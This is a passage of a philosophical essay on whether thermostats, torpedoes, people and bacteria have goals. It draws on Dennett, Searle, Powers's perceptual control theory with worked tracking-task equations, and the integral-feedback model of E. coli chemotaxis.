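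Requiring negative feedback works better. The torpedo has one part that measures the difference and another that uses energy from a battery to reduce it. If an engineer disconnects the microphones, the torpedo keeps going and its rudder still works, but it no longer follows ships. The pull on a pendulum resembles a correction because it gets stronger the further the weight is from the bottom, but no part of the pendulum measures that distance, so there is nothing similar to disconnect. Bedau objects to some of Nagel's proposals because a marble in a bowl also loses its tendency to return if someone shatters the bowl. But shattering the bowl removes the push back towards the centre, not a source of information about where the centre is. This distinction seems good enough to answer Taylor's worry about stones and pendulums, but it depends on looking inside the object, and so gives up the purely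 behavioural definition.

In a rejoinder, Taylor agreed that Rosenblueth and Wiener had cleared up some of his difficulties, but he was not satisfied. He accepted their complaint that he had not said what he thought purpose was. He held that purposeful behaviour comes from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Neither has to be conscious. If a man sits down and the chair collapses, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even though he never thought about it. Taylor also remarked that a person does not have to watch his own behaviour to find out what his purpose is.

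This is a good objection to defining purpose by behaviour, but not to mechanism, because an engineer doesn't have to watch the torpedo either. She can read the circuit diagram before the launch. Taylor's account also leaves open whether a machine could have beliefs and desires, and the argument about the thermostat begins with that question.

He also pointed out that the theory was not new. More than thirty years earlier, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a nearly identical one, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry defined purpose differently in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*. He thought that an action has a purpose when its agreement with what the agent expects determines it. A person can expect something that never happens.

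### Goals that never exist

People often try to reach goals that do not exist, as chemists did when they searched for nonexistent elements. Taylor's rejoinder mentions the problem this raises, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler later developed it. In one of his examples, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. If the door never opens, the dog still seems to be trying to get out, although it has not reached that goal by any route, let alone several. Explaining such behaviour by feedback makes the difficulty worse. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that reaching a goal requires "signals from the goal" at some point, and no signal can come from a goal that does not exist.

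If we drop the requirement that the behaviour ever succeeds, we need some other way to tell what the goal is. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The cat would crouch in the same way for a bird, so its behaviour doesn't show that it is waiting for a mouse. If the hole has been empty for weeks, both of Scheffler's problems arise, because there is no mouse to send the cat a signal and its behaviour fits more than one goal.

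If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it and adjusted its course as the mouse dodged. This is not enough to explain what it means for the cat to have a goal, because what an animal would do does not always match what it is trying to do. Tugby imagines a deep freeze outside the dog's cave. If the door opened, the dog might feel the cold on its nose and stay where it was, although it really was trying to leave a moment earlier. We could specify that the dog would leave if its goal did not change, but that uses the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is. Saying that it would leave in ideal circumstances has the same problem, because we need to know its goal to know which circumstances are ideal.

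Tugby asks what makes these claims about what the dog would do true. He suspects the answer must mention the dog's goals, and he proposes that goal-directedness is a power. He understands a power as a property directed by its nature towards a certain result, whether or not that result ever happens. If he is right, mechanistic explanations can't always replace explanations in terms of ends. His view isn't vitalism, because he thinks lifeless things have powers too. Salt, for example, has the power to dissolve even if nobody ever puts it in water.

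The torpedo would turn left if it heard a ship on the left because of how it is wired. An engineer can work this out from the circuit without mentioning goals. She may still accept that electrons and magnets have irreducible powers, but she would expect those powers to be the same in a torpedo whose wires someone had crossed, so they do not explain why one torpedo turns towards the ship and the other turns away. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a dog, and the deep freeze case shows how complicated it would have to be. That complexity is a reason to think the dog's goals are hard to work out, but not that they involve an extra ingredient.

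Another answer is that the system contains something that represents the goal. In *Teleology*, Tugby describes Fred Adams's version for the thermostat, in which the position of the dial represents the target temperature. Suppose that I set the dial to 30 degrees in a draughty house with a weak boiler. The boiler runs all day and the room never gets above 18. The room at 30 degrees never exists, so it sends no signals. The thermostat doesn't need any, because it compares the present temperature with a reference value that the dial has already fixed. A reference value is the value of a sensed quantity that a control system acts to maintain. The signals in feedback come from the present state of the room, so "signals from the goal" was the wrong description.

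Tugby objects that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything. He argues that a state has to be about something that does not exist in order to represent it, and many philosophers regard this sort of aboutness as a mark of minds. But the answer does not require the thermostat to represent anything, only to have a physical setting that determines when the boiler would switch off. Missing goals are therefore a problem for the 1943 wording, and for anyone who insists on looking only at behaviour, but not for the view that purpose is a kind of control.

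Scheffler's other problem is harder to solve. Suppose a ship tows a device that makes more noise than its propellers, and the torpedo hits the device. Did the torpedo miss its goal, the ship, or reach its goal, the loudest noise? Looking inside does not help much, since the circuit responds to noise and contains nothing that corresponds to a ship. If there is no noise, the two microphones produce equal signals, and the steering circuit has nothing to correct. The navy has no doubt that a torpedo that hits the device has missed. But hitting the ship is the navy's goal, and Rosenblueth and Wiener had refused to settle the question by asking the designer.

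The thermostat has the same problem. If somebody holds a candle under it on a freezing night, it switches the boiler off. We could describe it as keeping the room at 20 degrees and making a mistake, or as keeping its own sensor at 20 degrees and doing it perfectly. Both descriptions fit all of its behaviour and wiring.

### Three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had no objection to saying that the thermostat makes a mistake. In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), he credited it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and with the goal of keeping it all right. He credited it with little else, and held that it has no beliefs about its own beliefs and does not believe that it is a thermostat.

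His reasons were practical. He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. His example was the heating in his own house, which had made the upstairs too hot. One possibility was that an upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold, and another was that the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water temperature. Neither was mistaken. A valve had stuck, so the system could not do what it was trying to do. Using "believe" and "try" in this way helps a plumber distinguish a faulty sensor from a faulty valve and replace the right part.

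McCarthy agreed that nobody needs talk of beliefs to understand a thermostat, because its mechanism is so simple. Many thermostats contain a strip made from two metals, which bends as it warms and opens a switch. He used the example to make clear what we are doing when we ascribe beliefs, and partly to provoke people who thought the practice was always sloppy. He expected ascribing beliefs to be most useful for things whose structure we know little about.

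*The Teleological Mechanism*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, goes further and uses the 1943 classification to decide which things "care". It counts anything that uses its own energy and feedback to bring about a certain state as caring about that state, which includes people, plants, bacteria, AI systems and many other machines, and even evolution. A commenter replied that the same laws of physics apply to living and non-living matter, and that on close inspection he could not find any purpose in the atoms. The atoms are the wrong place to look, because they are alike in the two torpedoes and yet only one torpedo chases ships. But he also said that he couldn't tell where an organism ends and its surroundings begin, and the author conceded that we have to draw that boundary ourselves, according to our own purposes. It is then hard to see how caring could be a fact about the thing alone.

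Dennett gave the most careful defence of ascription. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He contrasted this with predicting it from the physics of its parts or from what it was designed to do, and we can predict an alarm clock in either of those ways without attributing beliefs to it. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires, because that is all it takes to have them.

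Dennett himself raised the objection that this standard seems to let in far too much. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. He answered that we could have predicted this just as easily without attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern. The standard therefore excludes it. The marble in the bowl is excluded for the same reason, because "it wants to reach the bottom" adds nothing to "it rolls to the bottom".

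It is less clear whether the thermostat meets the standard. Talk of beliefs adds little for anyone who can already predict the thermostat from its metal strip, but it might be very helpful to someone who has never seen inside one. If the standard is whether the intentional stance helps, the answer seems to depend on what the observer knows. The same could be true of people. A being that tracked every particle in a stockbroker's body could predict all her movements without supposing that she wanted anything. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss something real. The stockbroker could place the same order by telephone or by letter, in thousands of different wordings, with the same effect on the price. To see what all those movements have in common, the being would have to treat her as someone who wanted to buy shares.

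I think this reply answers objections that Bedau raises against a simpler view, on which a system is goal-directed only if it interests somebody. The reply is a claim about patterns in the world rather than about our curiosity.

On that view, nothing had goals before people existed, an undiscovered animal has none now, and a marble would acquire one as soon as somebody cared where it rolled. Dennett's standard has none of these consequences. The undiscovered animal has goals if someone could predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance, whether or not anyone ever tries.

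Dennett also pointed out that a thermostat's behaviour fits several goals, because its control part could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Only the sensor and the boiler attached to it have anything to do with heat. At most, it could be said to believe that something is too high or too low. He then imagined giving it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear them say they are cold, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably chilly. It could also choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the windows for draughts. With each addition, it becomes harder to find another job that the same device could do, or another description that fits everything it does. Eventually the only sensible description is that it wants to keep a particular room warm. Dennett thought there was no particular moment at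 which it began to want this.

This is a good answer to Scheffler's question about the cat. If a cat only ever crouched, we could not tell whether its goal was a mouse or a bird. But a real cat also pricks up its ears at scratching behind the wall and goes back to the holes where it has caught mice before, which fits a mouse much better than a bird. Similarly, the candle would not mislead the improved thermostat for long, because the thermostat could detect that everyone was still shivering. The drawback of this answer is that, for the simple thermostat and the torpedo, there may be no fact about which of several goals is the right one.

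### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

John Searle thought the whole approach confused having a mental state with behaving as if one had it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared a thirsty person with a lawn that someone calls thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. The person's thirst is an intrinsic mental state, but everyone understands the remark about the lawn as a figure of speech. Searle put the thermostat in the same category as the lawn. In 1980 he had criticised McCarthy for suggesting that a piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as our families do. If we ignore the distinction, he argued, we will have to say that water flowing downhill is trying to reach the bottom and cleverly finding the easiest way there.

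Dennett can answer the water example as he answered the lectern example, though that reply doesn't address Searle's main point. Searle accepted that as-if descriptions can be useful and lead to correct predictions, but he denied that this has anything to do with whether the thing described really wants something.

Searle was not a vitalist. He held that processes in the brain cause thirst and every other mental state, much as processes in the stomach cause digestion, and that these states are biological features of the brain. He also thought an artificial machine could have them if it had the brain's power to cause them. He accepted the premise that wanting is intrinsic, but rejected the conclusion that no mechanism could want anything, because he thought some arrangements of physical parts could. On his view, a thermostat wants nothing because its parts are in the wrong arrangement, and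 perhaps of the wrong kind.

Behaviour cannot settle which arrangements are right, because Searle's as-if states produce the same behaviour without the wanting. In the example of the car chasing a man, Searle would say that only the driver wants to run him over, though the car steered by a mechanism follows the same path. We know our own thirst directly. Searle inferred thirst in dogs from both their behaviour and their bodies. A dog behaves as if it were thirsty, and its eyes, skin and nervous system work much like ours, so it is reasonable to suppose that they have similar effects.

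This is sensible for dogs, but it gets weaker the less a creature resembles us. Searle answered that the question is one for neurobiology. If scientists found the process in the human brain that causes conscious states, they could look for it in simpler animals. That would be a real test, and Driesch never offered a comparable one for entelechy. But to find the process, scientists would have to compare people who are thirsty with people who are not, relying on what they say and do to tell them apart. Failing to find the process in another creature or a machine also would not prove that the creature or machine wanted nothing, because Searle allowed that something with a different structure might also be able to cause conscious states.

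Searle also tied intrinsic mental states closely to consciousness. He held that even an unconscious desire must be able, at least in principle, to become conscious. This helps explain his confidence about the thermostat, since hardly anyone thinks that a bent strip of metal is conscious. But someone who thinks that wanting is a kind of control can agree that the thermostat isn't conscious and still say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, because by "wants" she doesn't mean that it feels anything.

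## A person keeping a cursor on a target

A thermostat's owner sets its target temperature, but nobody can directly set another person's targets. William Powers, a medical physicist who studied psychology independently, built a theory of behaviour around this difference. According to his perceptual control theory, organisms vary their actions to keep their perceptions at reference values, which are set by processes inside the organism. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), Powers wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose."

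Powers thought a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* had misled psychologists. Wiener labelled the reference signal "input", because engineers build control systems for users who will set that signal. Psychologists took the word to mean a stimulus, and so treated a person's purpose as something that arrives through her senses. Powers also rejected the complaint that he was comparing people to machines, because the engineers of the 1930s had copied the machines from people. To build a device that could hold a meter at a chosen reading, they first had to study how a person does this.

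To test the theory, Powers used a task in which he could measure every relevant variable. A practised subject sat at a screen and held a stick that pivoted near the elbow. The cursor, a short bar of light, moved up and down over a grid of dots, and the subject had to keep it level with the middle row. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position to the sum of the stick's position and a slowly changing random disturbance. The disturbance was not shown on the screen, so the subject could detect it only through its effect on the cursor. Powers had used regular disturbances until a critic suggested that people were memorising them, so he switched to a random sequence that would repeat only after 37,000 hours.

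The cursor typically strayed from the middle by about 2% of the display's height. The handle moved a great deal, and its movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, found the same pattern in a simulated control system. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, −1 means that one rises in perfect step as the other falls, and 0 means that they have no such relation.

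| Pair | People (Powers) | Simulation (Kennaway) |
|---|---|---|
| Action and disturbance | above 0.99 in size, up to 0.998 | −0.999 |
| Perception and action | usually below 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Perception and disturbance | usually below 0.1 | 0.043 |

The disturbance can affect the subject's hand movements only through the cursor, yet the cursor has almost no correlation with the disturbance or the hand movements. A psychologist who looked for the cause of the hand movements by checking what they correlate with would rule out the cursor, even though it was the only thing the subject was responding to.

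### One loop in numbers

Let p be the cursor position that the person sees, o the contribution of her hand, d the disturbance and r the position she is trying to keep. G, the gain, is how strongly she responds to an error. Then

p = o + d and o = G(r − p).

Putting the second equation into the first gives p = G(r − p) + d, and therefore

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G) and o = G(r − d)/(1 + G).

Suppose that G is 100 and r is 10. When d is 5, the cursor is at 9.95 and the hand contributes 4.95. If d drops to −5, the cursor moves only to 9.85, while the hand's contribution rises to 14.85. The disturbance has changed by 10 units, the hand by 9.9 in the opposite direction, and the cursor by 0.1. Nothing in the loop measures the disturbance, but if the hand moved much less than this, the cursor would drift, the error would grow and the hand would move further. The loop can settle only when the hand has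 cancelled nearly all of the disturbance. Powers estimated that his subjects had a gain of at least 30. At a gain of 30, about 3% of the disturbance would reach the cursor.

The hand would also have contributed 14.85 if the disturbance had stayed at 5 and the person had decided to hold the cursor at 20. So an observer who sees only the handle cannot tell whether she has changed her mind or is resisting a new disturbance.

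These equations explain why the hand mirrors the disturbance, but not why it has no correlation with the cursor. If the loop worked exactly like this, hand and cursor would be perfectly correlated, because the hand's contribution is always 100 times the error, though the cursor would move very little. In a real person, small tremors and delays could hide such a slight movement. Powers's data also suggested that the hand keeps moving as long as there is an error, so its position depends on past errors as well as the present one. Kennaway's simulation worked this way, and he proves that a quantity that stays within limits has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change. The magazine The Psychologist lists the lack of a reliable statistical relationship between input and output as a prediction of Powers's theory, but the lack of one depends on details like these.

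The task is also relevant to the idea that a wanter is unpredictable by nature. Powers asked people to move the cursor in a slow rhythm. Their hands moved in the same rhythm until he switched on the disturbance. Then their hand movements became irregular, but the cursor kept its rhythm. In a harder version, the computer also distorted the handle's effect on the cursor, and Powers thought a bystander would hardly believe that the hand movements had anything to do with the pattern on the screen. This is the situation Byrnes described, in which an onlooker can predict the outcome but not the movements that produce it. In Powers's task, though, the unpredictability came from a random-number routine in the computer. If he had replayed the same disturbance, the subject would have had to make nearly the same movements again.

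A correlation of 0.998 is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because anyone who keeps the cursor still must move the handle against the disturbance, however her brain does it. According to a rival theory, active inference, the brain acts to make its predictions about its sensations come true. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a comparison in which perceptions guide action in both theories, but only active inference includes anticipation. People do seem to anticipate, since they lag behind a target that moves unpredictably but not behind one that moves in a regular wave. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) proposed that feedback could explain this without prediction, if people see a moving target as slightly further along than it is.

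Individual differences provide a better test than the size of the correlation. Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, had twenty adults follow a moving target for 45 one-minute runs, the last fifteen at least a week after the rest. They fitted a control loop to each person's early runs by adjusting its reference value, gain, delay and damping. These values differed from person to person and stayed fairly stable over the week, and each person's model simulated that person's later tracking better than other people's models did. This suggests that the loop captures something real about each person, although the study did not test it against a rival theory. *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020) lists such comparisons as work still to be done. The thirteen tracking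 studies in that review had only 53 participants in total.

### Finding out what someone is controlling

In another of Powers's experiments, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all four at once, two of them up when the other two went down. He asked the subject to choose one and hold it still. To discover which, an observer can use what Powers called the test for the controlled quantity:

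1. Guess which quantity the person is controlling.
2. Work out how much a disturbance would change it if nobody resisted.
3. Apply the disturbance, and compare the actual change with the expected one.
4. If the quantity changes about as much as expected, drop the guess and try another.
5. If it changes much less, look for the action that is cancelling the disturbance.
6. Stop the person from perceiving the quantity, and check that control fails.

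In this experiment, one cursor stayed still while the other three wandered. When a strip of cardboard covered the still cursor, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

A person can also control something other than a position. Powers next asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant, without telling them what it could be. Some kept two cursors level with each other. Suppose the disturbances put one cursor at 6 and the other at 2. Moving the handle by 2 units lowers the first and raises the second, so that both are at 4. If the first disturbance then rises to 10, moving the handle another 2 units puts both at 6. The difference between the cursors passes the test, although each cursor fails it because it keeps moving. Powers counted sixteen things that a subject could control with this one handle, though only one at a time.

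People are bad at guessing someone's goal by watching them. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers a video of two people holding pens in opposite ends of a pair of rubber bands knotted together. The experimenters had told the person on the left to keep the knot over a dot. To do this, he had to move the opposite way whenever the other person moved, and his pen left a trail that looked a bit like boxing kangaroos. None of the 102 people in the first study guessed his instruction. Many thought he was drawing something or copying his partner. In an online version, 13% of those new to the task got it right. Telling people to watch the knot did not help: five out of 40 succeeded, compared with four out of 39 who watched the pen.

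Willett and colleagues, who support Powers's theory, then simulated the man on the left with a loop that controlled only the knot. The simulated pen movements correlated with his at 0.98. He may still have been trying to do the opposite of his partner, because both goals require the same movements in this set-up. Giving his partner a stiffer rubber band would test this. He would pull further if he wanted to keep the knot over the dot. If he wanted only to mirror his partner, he would move as before and the knot would drift off the dot.

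The test also shows what the thermostat with a candle under it controls. The thermostat opposes anything that changes the temperature at its sensor, and does not respond to a cold corner until the cold air reaches the sensor, so it controls the temperature at the sensor. On Powers's theory, a system can control only what it senses, though someone could still describe the thermostat as trying to warm the room and making a mistake.

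Other researchers have proposed similar methods. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) borrows from engineering the idea that disturbing a system in a planned way reveals more about it than watching it, and argues that psychologists should measure behaviour this way. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), which compares animal communication with human speech, draws directly on Powers. It recommends finding out how many features of a sound or movement an animal can control independently, and how well the animal maintains them despite disturbances.

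Kennaway points out that the test works only with disturbances the system can counteract, and this matters for goals that are never reached. Suppose a person wants the cursor at 10, but her handle can contribute at most 12 units and the disturbance is −20. The cursor stays at −8 and she keeps the handle pressed against its stop. Her reference value is still 10, just as the dial in the draughty house still stood at 30 degrees, and she would move the cursor to 10 if the disturbance disappeared. Scheffler's dog, pawing at a door that never opens, could be in a similar state.

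But if an experimenter changes the disturbance from −20 to −25, the cursor drops by the full 5 units, as it would if she didn't care where it went. To discover her goal, he has to make the task easier, just as he has to open the door to discover the dog's.

### Where reference values come from

If a goal is a reference value, something has to set it. Powers proposed that one control loop sets the reference for another. In an example from Willett and colleagues, the man with the rubber band wants to follow instructions, so he adopts the goal of keeping the knot over the dot, and to do that he pulls on the band. *Building a deeply AI over a substrate you cannot retrain*, a 2026 paper that borrows some of Powers's ideas, lists eleven levels in his hierarchy of control loops. They run from the intensity of a sensation, through levels such as events and relationships, up to principles and whole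 systems of ideas.

Many theories of movement include a hierarchy. In Powers's, a higher level specifies a perception rather than a movement, so it needs no information about which muscles will be used. The woman who wants coffee does not have to plan for the laptop in her way, because the lower loops adjust for it. This arrangement is plausible for the lower levels. *Stability of performance in a hierarchical system during isometric force production* (2025) describes a separate line of research in which commands for a whole task are converted into settings for limbs and joints, and finally into the thresholds at which individual muscles respond to being stretched. Such findings don't show whether higher levels, such as principles, work in the same way. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) notes that robot designers use feedback everywhere but seldom arrange it in hierarchies.

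A hierarchy does not explain what sets the reference at the top level, where there is no higher loop to do so. Powers also proposed reorganisation, a process that changes the hierarchy itself when the existing loops cannot reduce a persistent error. This could explain how a person acquires new goals without someone inside her choosing them. But something must already count as an error before reorganisation can start, so some reference values must come from elsewhere. Evolution is the obvious source for the reference values that keep a mammal's body temperature steady. The regress then ends in the history of the species and requires no uncaused choice. However, reorganisation is still mostly a hypothesis, and Richard Marken, a leading supporter of the theory, wrote on Cambridge University Press's blog that research on purpose "is in its infancy".

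The contrast between organisms and thermostats is weaker than *Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for self-organising artificial systems, claims. According to the paper, a natural control system can always modify its own reference signal, whereas a thermostat's comes from its user. But nobody can decide to have a normal temperature of 35 degrees, and a thermostat with a motion sensor can lower its own setting when the house is empty. An internal reference can also have an external cause. Powers's subjects held the cursor on the middle row because he had asked them to. He was right that he could not set the reference directly. A subject could have agreed and then kept the cursor an inch too high, much as a pilot can deliberately hold the artificial horizon off centre to lose height, but that decision would have had causes too.

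### Wants without limits, and wants in conflict

*Ensoul* also states the central claim in its simplest form, that a reference signal specifies what a system "wants" to perceive. In a comment on Sourbut's *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2022), Kennaway defines a goal as the values towards which an entity steers its observations, but finds the word "wanting" too anthropomorphic for this.

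There are good reasons to connect wants with reference values. A reference value is physical and belongs to the system, whatever an observer thinks. It explains what the person would do if something got in her way, and it can exist without ever being satisfied. But the body contains many reference values that nobody would call wants. The woman wants coffee, not a temperature of 37 degrees in her liver or a particular tension in her forearm. We could say that only references high in the hierarchy are wants, but we would then need to know what distinguishes them from the lower ones.

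Even in the tracking task, the reference and the want can differ. Parker and colleagues note that the best-fitting reference is often a few pixels off the target, although the experimenter has asked for perfect alignment. Willett and colleagues found something similar with the rubber bands. Their simulation fitted best when its reference was a little to one side of the dot. The man wanted the knot over the dot, but they realised that he was looking at the board from an angle, which caused the offset.

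The claim that we control only perceptions faces a harder problem. A mother wants her children to be safe, and would refuse a drug that made her falsely believe they were. If she wanted only to perceive that they were safe, the drug should do just as well. Powers's theory can explain her refusal, because it includes an imagination mode in which people can simulate events without acting. When she imagines taking the drug, she imagines her children in danger, which is far from her reference. But this explanation makes the content of her want depend on what she can represent, and the loop equations do not specify what makes a signal in her brain represent her children's safety.

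Some desires also have no natural stopping point. Powers applied his equations to animals that press a lever for food. If a rat keeps its supply at 4 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, it will press 40 times a minute. If each pellet takes 20 presses, it will press 80 times. If the requirement goes back to 10 presses and the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rate should fall to 30, and with four free pellets a minute the rat should stop. Powers said that animals do press faster when each pellet takes more presses and stop when they get enough free food, though he expected the pattern to break down when the number of presses required was extreme.

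Someone who wants to be rich may not behave like this. We could give her a reference value of a trillion pounds, which would predict the same behaviour as wanting more and more. Or we could say she controls how fast her wealth grows, but then she should work less hard after a good year, and perhaps give money away if it grew too quickly. A loop that corrected shortfalls and ignored surpluses would avoid these predictions. The theory can therefore describe an open-ended desire, but to choose among these versions we have to see what she does when she gets more than expected. *How Purposeful Adaptive Responses to Adverse Conditions Facilitate Successful Auditory Functioning* (2025) bases a model of listening mainly on Powers's theory, but leaves long-term memory and the understanding of other minds to a larger account of cognition.

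The theory gives a clearer account of conflict. *The Take Control Course* describes a socially anxious person who steps back and forth during a conversation to keep the other person at a distance. Suppose she also wants to be close enough to hear. One loop acts to keep the distance at 10 units and another acts to keep it at 0, each with a gain of 100. If nothing else affects the distance, it settles at about 4.98, with one loop pushing outwards by about 502 units and the other inwards by about 498. Neither goal is met, and nearly all the effort cancels out. No real body could push that hard, so both loops would reach their limits and she could not oppose further disturbances.

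This is a good description of being torn, but people often settle such conflicts by deciding that one thing matters more. In Powers's theory, this requires a higher loop to change one of the references, or reorganisation to change the loops. Powers said that a subject controls whichever of the sixteen quantities she attends to. His larger models of human organisation were meant to explain this choice, which the single-loop model does not explain.

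Longing seems closer to the error than to the reference. A person whose cursor is on target still wants it there, but she doesn't long for it. Yet the loops that control her body temperature can have errors she never notices, so an error is not enough for longing. The smell of coffee can also make her want a cup much more than she did a minute ago, though her lack of coffee hasn't changed. Psychologists attribute such changes to incentive salience, the brain process that makes a cue or reward attractive. Powers could say that the smell raises a reference value or a gain, but his equations do not predict by how much, and they do not describe how it feels to miss the target. His computer model of the tracking task had three levels of control, and after its first move he could not distinguish its results from a real person's.

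## A bacterium swimming towards food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, can find food without nerves or instructions. It is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several thin filaments. While its motors turn one way, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forwards in a fairly straight run. When a motor reverses, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off again in a roughly random direction.

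The cell gets nearer to food, even though it can't choose its direction, because it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. Suppose a cell swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second, with food to the right. Its runs last 1.2 seconds on average to the right and one second to the left. An average run each way takes it 24 micrometres to the right and 20 back, so it gains 4 micrometres in 2.2 seconds.

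We can predict roughly where such a cell will end up but not the path it will take, as with the woman reaching for her coffee. In the bacterium, we can see why. The tumbles make the path unpredictable, and on their own they would take the cell nowhere in particular. The difference between 1 second and 1.2 seconds, which is not random, gives it a direction.

Unlike the torpedo, which compared the sounds at two microphones, the bacterium compares the present with the recent past. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in *Salmonella*, which swims in the same way. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a stronger solution of an attractant, a chemical that the bacteria swim towards. The solution was equally strong everywhere, so no direction was better than any other, but for a while the bacteria swam smoothly, as if they were all going the right way. When the researchers mixed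 them into a weaker solution, the bacteria tumbled.

### A memory made of methyl groups

The cell needs a memory to make this comparison, and biologists know what it consists of. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, describe how receptors on the cell form a complex with an enzyme called CheA. When a receptor is active, CheA attaches phosphate to another protein, CheY, which then binds to the motors and makes the cell tumble. When an attractant binds to a receptor, the receptor is less likely to be active, so the cell tumbles less.

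Without a second, slower process, a cell in a sugary pool would keep swimming straight until it left the pool. In this process, an enzyme called CheR adds chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and another called CheB removes them. Each tag makes a receptor more likely to be active. When the attractant increases, activity drops at once, and then tags build up over the next few minutes until activity is back where it started. The number of tags now reflects the concentration the cell has recently been in, and the cell has adapted, so it can respond to a further increase.

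It is not obvious why activity should return to exactly the same level. Barkai and Leibler proposed that CheR always works at full speed, while CheB can remove tags only from active receptors. In the simplest version of their model,

dM/dt = R − B × A/(K + A),

where M is the amount of tagging, A is the activity of the receptors, R is the rate at which CheR adds tags, B is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K describes how readily CheB binds to active receptors. Tagging stops changing only when

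A = KR/(B − R).

The attractant's concentration does not appear in this formula. Suppose K is 10, R is 1 and B is 3, so the resting activity is 5. If an attractant cuts the activity to 2, CheB removes tags at a rate of 0.5 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. Tags accumulate, and activity rises until it reaches 5, where the two rates are equal. If the attractant then disappears and activity jumps to 10, CheB removes tags at a rate of 1.5, and activity falls back to 5.

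Engineers call this integral feedback because the correction depends on the running total of past errors. According to *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025), the bacterium stores that total as the methyl groups on its receptors. In the simple loop where a person controlled a cursor, a small error always remained because the hand's contribution was proportional to the error. Integral feedback can remove the error completely because the correction keeps growing until the error is zero, then stays constant.

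Earlier models had reached the same result only by assuming that the reaction rates had precisely the right values. Barkai and Leibler randomly doubled or halved every rate and every protein concentration in their model, and over 80% of the altered versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. The time the cell took to adapt, about ten minutes in the original version, varied much more.

In the example above, if a cell has more CheR, so that R is 1.5, its resting activity is 10 instead of 5, but it still returns to 10 whatever the concentration of attractant. The model therefore predicts that cells with different amounts of these proteins will tumble at different rates and adapt at different speeds, but all adapt precisely. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this in living *E. coli* by systematically changing the amounts of the proteins. Resting behaviour and adaptation time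 varied strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback, and argued that any system that adapts this reliably must contain it in some form. Driesch had thought it absurd that a machine could stay the same after someone removed an arbitrary portion of it. The bacterium shows that a physical system can keep one of its properties constant while the quantities of its parts change a great deal, though it isn't a counterexample to Driesch's exact claim.

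It is less clear what the bacterium's goal is. If a goal is a reference value, the only goal in these equations is a receptor activity of 5. The cell finds food only because it is slow to reach this goal. If tagging were instantaneous, activity would never leave 5, and the cell would tumble equally often whichever way it swam. Swimming doesn't help restore activity to 5. When the cell heads towards food, activity drops, so it tumbles less and travels further in the same direction, which keeps activity low. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that this effect can keep a moving cell's receptors far from their resting state, so perfect adaptation does not by itself explain how well the cell navigates.

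A supporter of Powers could reply that the cell controls how fast the attractant is increasing, and keeps tumbling until the increase is fast enough. This fits the mechanism better. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, integral feedback makes the system respond to how fast its input changes. The response also depends on the relative change, so a rise from 100 to 110 has about the same effect as a rise from 10 to 11. But even then, the cell has no reference value for the amount of food it gets, just as nothing in the torpedo's circuit corresponded to a ship.

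### Whose goal it is

An engineer could build all of this into a small robot. Many biologists and philosophers accept the mechanism but still think the bacterium has its goal in a way that the torpedo does not. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, calls the goals of missiles and thermostats derivative, because their designers determine them, whereas organisms determine their own. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who made it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, holds that every goal must begin with an agent, so we should explain the purposes of artefacts by those of organisms, whereas the cyberneticists explained the purposes of organisms by those of artefacts.

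The difference between a machine's goals and a bacterium's cannot be that the machine has a designer. If chemists assembled an *E. coli* cell molecule by molecule, it would swim, feed and divide like any other, and it would be odd to say that it was looking for sugar on the chemists' behalf. Anyone who thinks that machines only borrow their goals from their designers therefore needs to find a difference between the torpedo and the bacterium as they are now.

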